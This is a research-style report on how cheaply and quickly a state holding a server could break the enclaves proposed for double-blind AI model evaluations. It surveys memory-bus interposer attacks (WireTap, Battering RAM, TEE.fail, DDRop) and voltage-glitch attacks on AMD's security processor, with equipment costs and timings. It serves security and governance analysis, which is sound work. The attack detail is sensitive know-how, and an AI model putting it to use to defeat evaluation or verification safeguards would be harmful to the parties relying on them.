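# The cost and time for a state to break a trusted execution environment on hardware it holds

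## What the host state is attacking and what counts as a break

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a processor that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. It keeps code and data secret from whoever operates the computer, and it lets the chip prove to an outsider which software it is running. Arm, Apple and Intel released early commercial versions between 2004 and 2015. Intel's version protected a single application. Newer confidential virtual machines protect a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. Intel sells this technology as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD as SEV-SNP. Cloud companies rent these machines to customers who want to process data without the cloud company being able to read it.

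AI governance researchers have proposed using enclaves to let rival governments test each other's AI models. The machine's operator could then be a state with an intelligence service and a chip laboratory. It is an open question how much money and time such a state would need to break into the enclave, and the answer depends on what it has to defeat.

### Two states and one server

Suppose two rival states agree to run a single evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) to see whether it has dangerous abilities. One state, the host state, controls the building where the server is kept. The other, the relying state, owns the model. The relying state sends the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the server in encrypted form, and the host state supplies the test questions. Unless the host state breaks the server's trusted execution environment,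 it learns nothing about the model except its score.

The roles can also be reversed, so that the server runs the host state's own model and the relying state supplies the questions. The weights then never leave the host state, but the relying state depends on the enclave to keep its questions secret and to return a true score.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe evaluations of this sort between governments. Enclaves would help show that the right model is being tested and that neither side's secrets leak, but not that the test is any good. They thought the technique would be ready in one to four years and were unsure whether existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expected that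 states could probably circumvent on-chip security features until research on those features had advanced substantially.

Friendly parties have already rehearsed the procedure. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot run by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot used a machine on Microsoft's cloud that combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on the computation took the rest. Both assets were public, as OpenMined's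 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, so the pilot tested the procedure but gave nobody a reason to attack it.

Tests with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions inside an enclave. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), that run used Intel's TDX with an H100 on Google's own cloud. Google owned the model, operated the machines and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. This reverses the example, putting Google in the host's position. One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, also accepted that it could not inspect all of the model's code. Partners can accept such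 terms, but a rival state would have to assume that the host would exploit them.

### How the enclave protects the run

At the factory, the manufacturer burns a different set of secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Real designs use several keys in a chain. The attestation key, which signs the chip's reports about itself, matters most to an attacker.

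When the server starts, it loads software in layers: firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the programs that run the evaluation. In a measured boot, each layer computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that layer changes. The chip keeps these hashes in special registers as a record of what the server has loaded.

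To confirm from a fingerprint that the server runs the agreed software, both states must be able to build that software from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise they know only that the server runs some fixed program. Trask, Messing and colleagues concede that outsiders could not fully do this in the Google pilot, because the build process takes private signing keys as an input. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, are closed, so both states have to trust the vendor for those. An enclave's trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure.

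Memory encryption protects the data while the evaluation runs. A processor has little storage of its own and keeps most of its working data in separate memory chips. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key, which it uses to encrypt whatever it sends to memory and decrypt whatever it reads back. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. An operator who taps the memory therefore finds ciphertext. By design, the data is still unencrypted inside the processor, which could not otherwise compute on it. The design also lets an observer see the pattern of memory accesses (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

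Before it sends anything, the relying state asks the enclave for an attestation report signed with the attestation key. The report contains the fingerprints, the firmware versions and a random number that the relying state has just chosen, which stops the host from replaying an old report. It also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup, which ties the encrypted connection to that enclave. The relying state checks the signature against the vendor's certificates, compares each fingerprint with the expected value and can refuse firmware older than a version it has set.

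The relying state releases the key that decrypts the weights only after it accepts the attestation report. Until then, the server holds none of its secrets. The enclave then loads the model, runs the questions, sends out the score, deletes its data and shuts down. Once the relying state has released the key, it has no further control, and only the hardware keeps the host state from getting the weights.

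### How the GPU joins the enclave

Frontier models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own cores and memory that the main processor's encryption does not cover, so the enclave has to include both processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The GPU starts up in a confidential state and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. In a server with several GPUs, the links between them also carry encrypted data. The relying state checks two reports together, one from Intel's processor and one from NVIDIA's chip, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of signatures has been verified. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode, but ACM Queue notes that the attestation report shows when it is on, so the host state cannot use it without a careful verifier noticing.

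Two features of this design help an attacker. First, the weights are in plaintext inside the GPU's protected memory, according to the technical notes *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, because the cores could not use them otherwise. Second, the GPU's protection depends on the processor's. SecurityWeek quotes researchers who broke Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines and found that this also broke GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's scheme uses those virtual machines as its anchor of trust. The host state can therefore choose whichever chip is cheaper to attack.

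*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the system's design together from scattered documents and experiments, because only the kernel module, the driver code that runs in the operating system, is open source. This secrecy means an attacker has to spend money on the same reconstruction, but it also leaves the relying state little it can inspect before it trusts the chip.

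### Three kinds of break

The host state can defeat the arrangement in three ways, which differ in what the state gains and when the attack must be ready.

The host state can extract the weights, the questions or the answers while the enclave is processing them, for instance by tapping the connection between processor and memory. The enclave is still genuine and its attestation report is still true. The equipment has to be working before the evaluation ends. If the model is spread over several servers, the host state may have to attack each of them to get all of the weights.

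The host state can forge the attestation by extracting an attestation key and signing a report that describes the agreed software while the machine runs something else. The relying state then hands its decryption key to an unprotected computer, or receives a score that the host state made up. Gloria Z observes that the forger no longer needs the chip once it has the key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical fingerprints that still verified at Intel's highest trust level. The forgery has to be ready earlier than a tap, because the relying state checks the report before it sends the model. But a single stolen key may be enough, and the host state can take it from a spare machine beforehand unless the relying state accepts reports only from chips it has registered.

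The host state can also record encrypted traffic during the run and try to recover the secrets afterwards. NVIDIA's release notes for its H100 confidential computing software warn that a sophisticated attacker with physical access could capture ciphertext and then try to break the ciphertext or the key. The notes list a missing key-rotation feature as a known issue and advise users to restart their virtual machines to get new keys. Since the processor destroys the memory key when the enclave stops, a recording is useless unless the host state can break the encryption itself or obtain the key from something that outlasts the run. This is the least certain of the three routes, but it allows the most time, because only the recording has to happen during the run and the host state can work on it for as long as the weights keep their value.

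A defense can stop one of these breaks without stopping another. Meta told Ars Technica, for its October 2025 article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that WhatsApp has extra protections that would stop such attackers from impersonating its servers. Protections of that sort address forgery but don't stop an attacker from reading the genuine server's memory.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' terms

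A vendor's threat model lists the attacks that a product is meant to withstand. The important omission for the host state is physical attacks. Intel and AMD put them out of scope, and NVIDIA excludes at least the most invasive ones for its enclave.

In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that reads traffic on the memory connection of current servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responded that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company plans no mitigation. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had given the same answer to an earlier attack that needed access to the motherboard. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. The evidence for NVIDIA is less direct because it comes from a third-party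 document, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, which lists opening the chip package and probing the memory inside it as out of scope.

Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they exclude from their threat models. Academics reported a way to run their own code on AMD's security processor. The attack also required physical access, so AMD called it outside the threat model, but it released firmware updates anyway, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Vendors decide case by case, however, and updates cannot fix some weaknesses. The Ethereum forum post argues that microcode cannot repair Intel's memory-encryption engine. If that is right, the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

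Critics find it odd to exclude physical attacks. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against, and the security veteran HD Moore told Ars Technica much the same. Public descriptions of the technology add to the confusion. NVIDIA's introduction to confidential computing lists physical attacks among the dangers to virtual machines, and a RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a digital-asset firm's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

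The vendors' choice is commercially reasonable because a cloud company has locked cages, cameras and a reputation to lose, which protect against many of the attacks that the chip does not. In the running example, however, the adversary is the host state, which owns the cages, employs the guards and can put the server on a laboratory bench for a month before the evaluation. The relying state cannot make up for this by requiring the latest patches, since the forged Intel report showed an up-to-date status.

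Trask, Messing and colleagues say the enclave's guarantee fails if the operator and the chipmaker collude. A host state that could force a chipmaker to certify a false key would not need a laboratory, which is why Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. Estimates of the cost of breaking an enclave make sense only if the vendor does not help the host state.

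### Cost, time and the published price

Development cost is what the host state spends once to devise an attack that works on the chosen hardware. It includes salaries, laboratory time, practice machines and any zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities that the vendor does not know about. Per-machine cost is what the state then spends to apply the attack to each machine. Together they give the total:

total cost = development cost + number of machines × per-machine cost

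If development cost $5 million and each machine added $20,000 (figures chosen only for the arithmetic), an attack on one server would cost $5.02 million and an attack on a thousand would cost $25 million. For a single evaluation on one server, nearly all the money would go into development, so cheap tools for the final step would hardly change the total.

Measuring time requires two more quantities, lead time and attack time. Lead time runs from the moment the host state learns which hardware the evaluation will use to the end of the evaluation. Attack time is how long the finished attack takes on the target machine. To read data during the run, the host state must complete its remaining development work and the attack itself within the lead time. To obtain the weights with a forged report, it must finish sooner, before the relying state releases them. Because anyone can buy the processors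 that enclaves run on, a state may have studied a given processor model for years and finished most of the development work before the lead time begins.

Published attacks usually come with a price, which is usually low. The blog Unmitigated Risk puts the TEE.fail device at about $1,000. That figure is close to a per-machine cost and excludes the labour of developing the attack. Intel's notice credits six researchers at two universities and a private company, who were extending their own earlier work. If each had spent half a year on it at $200,000 a year (assumed figures, since the notice gives none), the labour would have cost $600,000, about 600 times the price of the device.

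A state would also have to do work that academics can skip. A research team can crash its test machine repeatedly and needs to succeed only once to publish. The host state may get only one attempt, on a date fixed by treaty, while the relying state watches for interruptions and perhaps sends inspectors. The host state would have to rehearse on identical machines until the attack worked reliably, and then hide the equipment. If the vendor patched the flaw in the meantime, the state would have to redo some of the work.

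Other corrections lower the cost. TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system, which the host state already has and an outside attacker would have to gain. A state that already has a chip laboratory does not have to pay to build one. Once a method is published, the host state pays only to reproduce the attack and make it reliable, because academics have already paid for most of the development. If nobody has publicly broken the chip, the state has to pay for all of the development itself.

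## Laboratory attacks on the link between processor and memory

A server's memory modules plug into sockets on the motherboard, and the wires between them and the processor form the memory bus. Anyone who opens the case can reach it. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that break current enclaves through this bus: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. Each attack leaves the processor itself alone and places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to observe or disturb the traffic.

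For a thief or a dishonest technician, the hard part is getting to the machine. The host state already owns it, so it has to pay only for equipment and the work of making the method function, though it risks detection by the relying state.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt each block of data using a secret key and the block's address in memory, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses against physical attacks. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

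An observer can recover secrets without the encryption key if the same data written to the same address always encrypts to the same result. Suppose a program writes the six-bit secret 100011 to one address, two bits at a time. At that address the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 encrypt to K, Q, B and W (letters standing in for long strings of bits). An observer on the bus has already watched the program write known pairs there and has noted which letter goes with which pair. When the program writes the secret, the observer sees B, K, W and reads off 10, 00, 11. If the processor mixed something new into every write, the letters would change each time and the observer's list would be useless.

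The method works only when a block of data has few possible values. The cipher works on blocks of 128 bits, and a block of unpredictable data has far too many possible values to list in a dictionary. Most blocks of model weights are this unpredictable because each holds eight 16-bit weights, so the host state could not expect to read the weights directly off the bus. Cryptographic keys are much more exposed because signing software handles them in small pieces. The right key is also enough for the host state's purpose, since it can be used to forge an attestation report or decrypt the message that unlocks the weights.

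The other weakness is that current server enclaves do not guarantee freshness, which means that data read from memory is the latest version written there. Suppose a security setting is "open" while the machine starts up, and the processor then changes it to "closed". If an attacker blocks that write, the old ciphertext stays in memory, and the processor later decrypts it to a valid "open". *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. The attacker needs to control which version the processor gets back, but does not need to decrypt anything.

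Intel once sold a version of its SGX enclave for personal computers that avoided these weaknesses by varying the encryption on every write and protecting against replay. Intel gave up both protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to the conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). To protect against replay, a processor has to track the current version of every block of memory. If each block is 64 bytes, 512 megabytes contains about 8 million blocks and 1 terabyte about 17 billion. The processor cannot hold 17 billion version numbers on the chip, so it would have to keep them in the same exposed memory and check them with further reads, which would slow every access.

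### WireTap and Battering RAM

The two attacks of early autumn 2025 worked on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory generations now in use. Intel says both attacks were on its third-generation Xeon processors.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted SGX with a passive interposer, which only listened to the memory bus. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and slowed the bus so that the equipment could keep up. They also needed control of the server's software to force data out of the processor's internal cache and into memory. They then exploited the deterministic memory encryption to recover the machine's attestation key. With that key, according to a statement by the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025), an attacker can pass for genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

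Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer, a device that changes what reaches the memory. KU Leuven puts the device's cost at less than 50 euros. It makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can capture encrypted data from one region and replay it in another. This allowed the researchers to read and write any enclave memory in plaintext on SGX, and to falsify the attestation of a confidential virtual machine on AMD's SEV-SNP.

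The same group had already shown how an attacker could set up such overlapping addresses without an interposer. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes an attack that cost about $10, needed one-time access to a memory module and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD now check for overlapping addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses later (designers' website, quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

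Neither attack works unchanged on newer servers that use DDR5, the current memory generation. DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical, and runs too fast for WireTap's original equipment. For about four weeks, a relying state could have hoped that choosing a DDR5 machine would solve the problem.

### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU report

On 28 October 2025, most of the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which extended their passive attack to DDR5. The attack worked on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 servers, and Intel's notice also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, mainly because the team used outdated logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals) not designed for DDR5.

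The team's cheap equipment could watch only one memory channel, which made the rest of the work harder. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX or SGX, which on DDR5 means 16 channels. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to work out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then alter the operating system so that the data they wanted travelled over the channel they could watch. They also had to synchronise the enclave with their recording. The host state could do the same, since it runs the operating system, but the $1,000 does not include this skilled labour.

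The main result was an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one small enclave signed by Intel, and the team recovered its key by observing a single signing operation. They could then sign any report, on any computer. On AMD, they recovered signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the operator's software, but the ciphertext still travels over the wires to memory, where an interposer can record it.

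Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers share one master key inside SGX enclaves. They read a private key out of one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. In the running example, the enclave creates a key at startup to secure its connection with the relying state. If the host state could read that key off the bus, it could decrypt the message that unlocks the weights, even though the attestation report was accurate.

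TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Ordinarily, the processor's enclave confirms that the GPU in the report is the one it is using, but the researchers could fake that confirmation because they could forge the processor's report. They ran a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model outside any enclave, and both passed NVIDIA's check.

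A host state could use this by keeping one genuine GPU in confidential mode to answer the relying state's challenges while running the model on other, unprotected GPUs. The relying state would receive two valid signatures and release the weights to an unprotected machine. If the relying state accepted reports only from particular GPUs, the host state would have to answer with one of those, but it could still run the model on others.

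One of the team's targets was BuilderNet, a system in the Ethereum blockchain that runs in TDX. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production instance in a laboratory and that the attack required physical access, so the company's threat model did not change. That is a fair answer from an operator that controls where its machines are kept, but it doesn't reassure a relying state, because the host state has physical access to the production machine and can set up a laboratory around it.

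### DDRop and Intel's two integrity modes

TEE.fail could only read data on the memory bus, and its equipment had to slow the bus, which makes the attack easier to notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026 by researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, removed both limits. It affects Intel TDX, Intel's server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

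The interposer makes the memory ignore chosen writes without the processor detecting it. The old contents remain in memory, and the processor accepts them as current because there is no freshness check. On TDX, the researchers used this to tamper with the tables that control which memory each virtual machine can access. A virtual machine they controlled could then access memory belonging to other virtual machines. The attack does not require a bug in the victim's software.

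How much the attacker gains depends on how the owner has set up TDX. Intel (2026) defines two modes. In logical-integrity mode, the default, the processor encrypts memory but adds no cryptographic check of its contents. In cryptographic-integrity mode, it also stores a 29-bit check value computed from the data. If an attacker scrambles the data, it will match its check value only by chance, about once in 537 million (2^29) tries.

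In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked a running TDX virtual machine. Each TDX virtual machine has a setting that forbids the operator from inspecting it. The researchers could overwrite this setting but not choose its new value, because the victim's memory uses a different key and whatever they write decrypts to random bits. Allowing inspection requires changing only one bit, so each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The operator can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original ciphertext, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged.

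This would be a near-perfect attack for the host state. The relying state would check a true report from genuine software and send the key that decrypts the weights, and the host state would then read the key from the enclave's memory.

Cryptographic integrity prevents this attack because the noise would fail the check, but it does not prevent forgery. The attacker starts its own virtual machine, containing a backdoor, and overwrites the record of what that machine loaded with the record of the agreed software. The processor then signs a report that describes the agreed software. The integrity check does not detect this because the table entries and the record both belong to the attacker's virtual machine, so they are under the right key and their check values match. A dropped write also passes the check, because the old data still matches its old check value.

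The relying state should therefore require cryptographic integrity, which protects a genuine enclave from being read in this way, but it cannot use this mode to check whether the enclave is genuine. Accepting reports only from a registered chip does not establish this either, because with DDRop the registered chip itself signs the false report.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the attack's effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited than its effect on Intel's defenses, though AMD's design also lacks a freshness check. A state that could choose between the two would have some reason to prefer AMD for now. But Battering RAM and BadRAM both defeated SEV-SNP's attestation on DDR4, and one paper is weak evidence that nobody will do the same on DDR5.

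### What the prices leave out

Equipment prices have fallen sharply. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the price of a setup that can watch the memory bus at about $170,000, citing *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019). That team, which included an engineer from the memory manufacturer SK Hynix, attacked SGX by recording the memory addresses the processor requested, which the older design did not encrypt. TEE.fail brought the price below $1,000. The parts for one DDRop system cost $159 when its designers built ten at a time, roughly a thousandth of the $170,000 figure.

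Some of this fall in cost is a correction, because Chuang and colleagues consider $170,000 a vast overestimate. The equipment may never have had to cost that much. The devices also differ in what they can attack: Battering RAM came a year before DDRop and cost less, but worked only on the slower memory. One of the researchers' aims was to show that attacks could be cheap, because operators of blockchain networks had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could attack their enclaves. Chuang and colleagues explicitly asked whether hobbyists could do it.

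The difference between $170,000 and $159 hardly matters to a state. Labour costs could matter, but the published totals leave them out. De Meulemeester and colleagues state that their $159 figure excludes research and development as well as assembly. The figure covers a single interposer system, so it also leaves out the servers they practised on. The table shows how many people worked on each device and what the researchers or the press have reported about speed.

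| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Named researchers | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | 7 | 45 minutes to extract the key, with the interposer in place |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | 4 | turns active at the flip of a switch |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | 6 | a single signing operation exposes the key |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | 9 | minutes to install, then software only |

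Five of the six people behind TEE.fail had worked on WireTap, and all four people behind Battering RAM later worked on DDRop. These two groups improved their own methods over several projects, and a newcomer would have to learn much of what they already knew.

None of the four teams has published how many hours it spent, but the labour can be estimated roughly from the disclosure dates. DDRop was disclosed about a year after Battering RAM. If the nine DDRop researchers together did one to nine years of full-time work, at an assumed $200,000 per person per year, the labour cost $200,000 to $1.8 million, or about 1,300 to 11,000 times the price of the parts. Even this range is uncertain, because the work may have begun before Battering RAM was disclosed and vendors usually receive months of notice before publication.

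Failed attempts are also missing, because researchers rarely report an interposer that did not work or a processor they could not break. A state starting from nothing would have to expect some failures of its own and could not know beforehand how many.

However, the host state can build on published work. The DDRop team has released its circuit designs, firmware and attack code, and the Battering RAM team has published what others need to build its device. The original teams' labour is therefore a better guide to the cost of attacking a server that these methods do not cover than one that they do.

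### Minutes, an hour or a year

The reported times look inconsistent because they refer to different stages of the work. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap researchers extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, with the interposer already in place and the method already working. DDRop's "minutes" are the time it takes to install the board. TEE.fail's single signing operation is the amount of traffic the attacker has to observe, and excludes the preparation needed to observe it. The year between Battering RAM and DDRop is the only figure that indicates development time, and it is a rough one.

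In the running example, installation and extraction count as attack time and everything else counts as development. A host state with a rehearsed method would need perhaps an hour or two with the machine. It would have to fit the interposer before the server started, because removing a memory module from a running server would crash it. After that, the state could work entirely through software, with nobody near the machine.

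The host state can extract an attestation key days or weeks before an evaluation. Finishing the evaluation in less than the 45 minutes that extraction takes, as the UK pilot did in 28 minutes, therefore doesn't prevent the attack. A short run helps only against an attack that has to happen during the run, such as reading the enclave's memory with DDRop. Even then, the host state only has to copy the memory before the enclave deletes its data, and it can analyse the copy later.

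A relying state gains more by shortening the time between the host's first access to the machine and the start of the evaluation. If the relying state delivered the server itself on the morning of the evaluation and watched the room, the host state might have no chance to open the case. But the DDRop paper warns of attackers who swap in modified memory modules during transit, so an inspector would have to recognise an altered module as well as an extra circuit board.

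### The vendors' replies and the available defenses

Intel and AMD responded to DDRop as they had to the earlier attacks, saying that it requires physical access and so falls outside their threat models. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel says that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against an attacker with physical access, and cites a 2021 paper in which it had already said so. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

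That decision limits what the relying state can learn from attestation. When a vendor accepts that it has a flaw, it can carry out a TCB recovery, in which it releases a patch, issues new keys or certificates and marks unpatched machines as out of date. Attestation then shows which machines have the patch. These attacks have no patch. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory-encryption engine through a microcode update, and SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software or firmware updates would not fix their attack. Vulnerable machines therefore keep their up-to-date status, and the relying state cannot demand a patched version instead.

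Stronger memory encryption would help most, because the protection would sit inside the processor and work no matter who held the server. A cipher that varied with every write would defeat the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail, and a freshness check would detect the writes that DDRop drops. But both require new hardware. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned such strong cryptography, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. A treaty that had to use commercial chips this year would have to do without these protections. A slower processor with a smaller protected memory might still be acceptable for a single evaluation, where security matters more than speed, if somebody were willing to design and produce it.

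Intel recommends its cryptographic-integrity mode as additional protection against Battering RAM and similar attacks. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It is worth having, but its check values only detect changes, so they cannot detect TEE.fail, which changes nothing in memory.

Detecting interposers at startup is a weaker defense. After BadRAM, vendors added a check for overlapping addresses, but Keysight (2025), a maker of test instruments, points out that Battering RAM creates them only after such checks have stopped. Software in the enclave could measure memory speed throughout the run, which might expose equipment that slows the bus. However, DDRop works at full speed, and the attacker can delay activating its switches indefinitely. The host state can also buy the same server and test its interposer against every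 published check beforehand.

Other defenses try to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have begun to verify that a server is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only listed processors. Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines. These measures help a customer who trusts Google's data centres and wants to be sure that the server is in one, but they offer no protection when the attacker controls the trusted site. For a treaty, someone other than the host state would have to endorse the machine, such as a neutral country or a joint team of guards who had kept the server in sight since it left the factory.

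Manufacturers could also put the memory inside the processor's package, where there is no exposed bus to tap. De Meulemeester and Wilke list this among the principled countermeasures, but note that it is inflexible and limits the amount of memory. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have their memory in the package. To reach it directly, an attacker would have to open the package, which requires different equipment and could destroy the chip. Current AI servers still pair these GPUs with a processor whose memory is on the motherboard, so the host state can attack the processor instead of the GPU.

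### An upper bound on the cheapest route

The total cost of breaking an enclave is the cost of the cheapest route that works:

cost of a break = the smallest of (cost of route 1, cost of route 2, cost of route 3, and so on)

Nobody outside the intelligence services knows every way to break a trusted execution environment, so a published attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum cost. For a current Intel server with DDR5 memory and no guards except the host's own, that limit is now low. The attack requires a device that costs a few hundred dollars at most and the labour of reproducing and rehearsing a public method. The published experiments cannot rule out that a state has a method that is cheaper or harder to detect.

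These results also give little information about a hardened design. If the relying state could obtain a processor with fresh, randomised memory encryption, or one with all its memory in the package, attacking the memory bus would no longer work or would become much more expensive. The cost of a break would then be the cost of the next cheapest route, which might be a software flaw or an attack that disturbs or opens the chip itself. That cost has no fixed relation to $159.

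## Laboratory attacks on the chip itself

If the relying state obtained a server whose memory link was secure against interposers, the host state would have to extract the secrets from inside the processor. Data there is still in plaintext, and the manufacturer has burned in the secret behind the attestation key.

Engineers can attack the chip itself in four main ways. They can disturb it so that it makes a mistake, measure its power draw and the electromagnetic field around it, read its transistors with light through the back of the silicon, or take the circuit apart to image or rewire it. Disturbing a chip can require less than $200 of equipment and has worked on AMD's server processors. Imaging a whole circuit requires a laboratory worth millions of dollars, and published work lags behind the chips that run frontier models.

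### Faults in AMD's security processor

A processor computes reliably only within a range of supply voltages. A very short dip in voltage, called a glitch, can make it skip an instruction or get a comparison wrong. In fault injection, the attacker times such a disturbance to occur during a security check.

Buhren and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used a voltage glitch to attack AMD's server processors. Each of these chips contains a small, separate security processor that starts before the main cores, loads the firmware for AMD's enclaves and holds their attestation keys. Its first program is in read-only memory, so AMD cannot change it after manufacture. The program reads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to verify the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own key in the flash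 chip and dropped the voltage during the comparison. When the timing was right, the security processor accepted their key and ran any firmware they had signed with it.

They did this with a hobbyist's microcontroller, soldered to the lines that carry commands from the processor to its voltage regulator. The microcontroller reset the machine after each failure and could make about 1,100 attempts an hour. The team attacked one chip from each of three generations, Zen 1 to Zen 3. On each, they spent about 30 minutes narrowing down the settings by hand, then waited less than six hours for a first success. With the final settings, between 0.13% and 0.20% of attempts succeeded, and the average wait ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

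The host state could use this attack in two ways. It could load altered firmware on the evaluation server that does not enforce the ban on debugging, then use the security processor to decrypt the enclave's memory. The attestation report would still pass, because the enclave's fingerprint does not cover that firmware. The state could also extract the attestation key from a separate processor it had bought and use it to forge reports elsewhere. A better memory link would not prevent either use, because the attacker's code runs inside the component that controls the encryption.

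AMD designed its newer attestation key so that a firmware update would make a stolen key worthless. The chip starts from a secret number and hashes it repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. For a single firmware component, version 10 takes 245 hashes and version 11 takes 244. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so a thief with the result for version 10 can compute the one for version 9 but not the one for version 11. Buhren and colleagues defeated this by labelling their own firmware version 255, the highest possible. Their code then received the unhashed secret, from which they could compute the Zen 3 chip's key for every version, including unreleased ones. Other researchers have since extracted the root of this key chain on the Zen 3 server line with software alone, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026).

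Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, applied the glitch to Zen 2 and Zen 3 desktop and laptop processors to extract the secret behind the firmware TPM, a built-in key store that helps encrypt a computer's disk. Their parts cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary. With practice, they needed two to three hours for a device they had not attacked before. They point out that the secret never changes, so an attacker can take it before the owner receives the machine. The secret behind a server chip's attestation key is just as permanent, so a treaty that accepts only registered chips would gain little if the host state had held a vulnerable chip for a few hours before registration.

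Because the weakness lies in the hardware and the read-only program, Jacob and colleagues expected no fix before the next processor generation. Neither experiment tested a processor newer than Zen 3, so they don't show whether AMD's current Zen 5 servers would withstand the same attacks. A state would have to buy one and test it.

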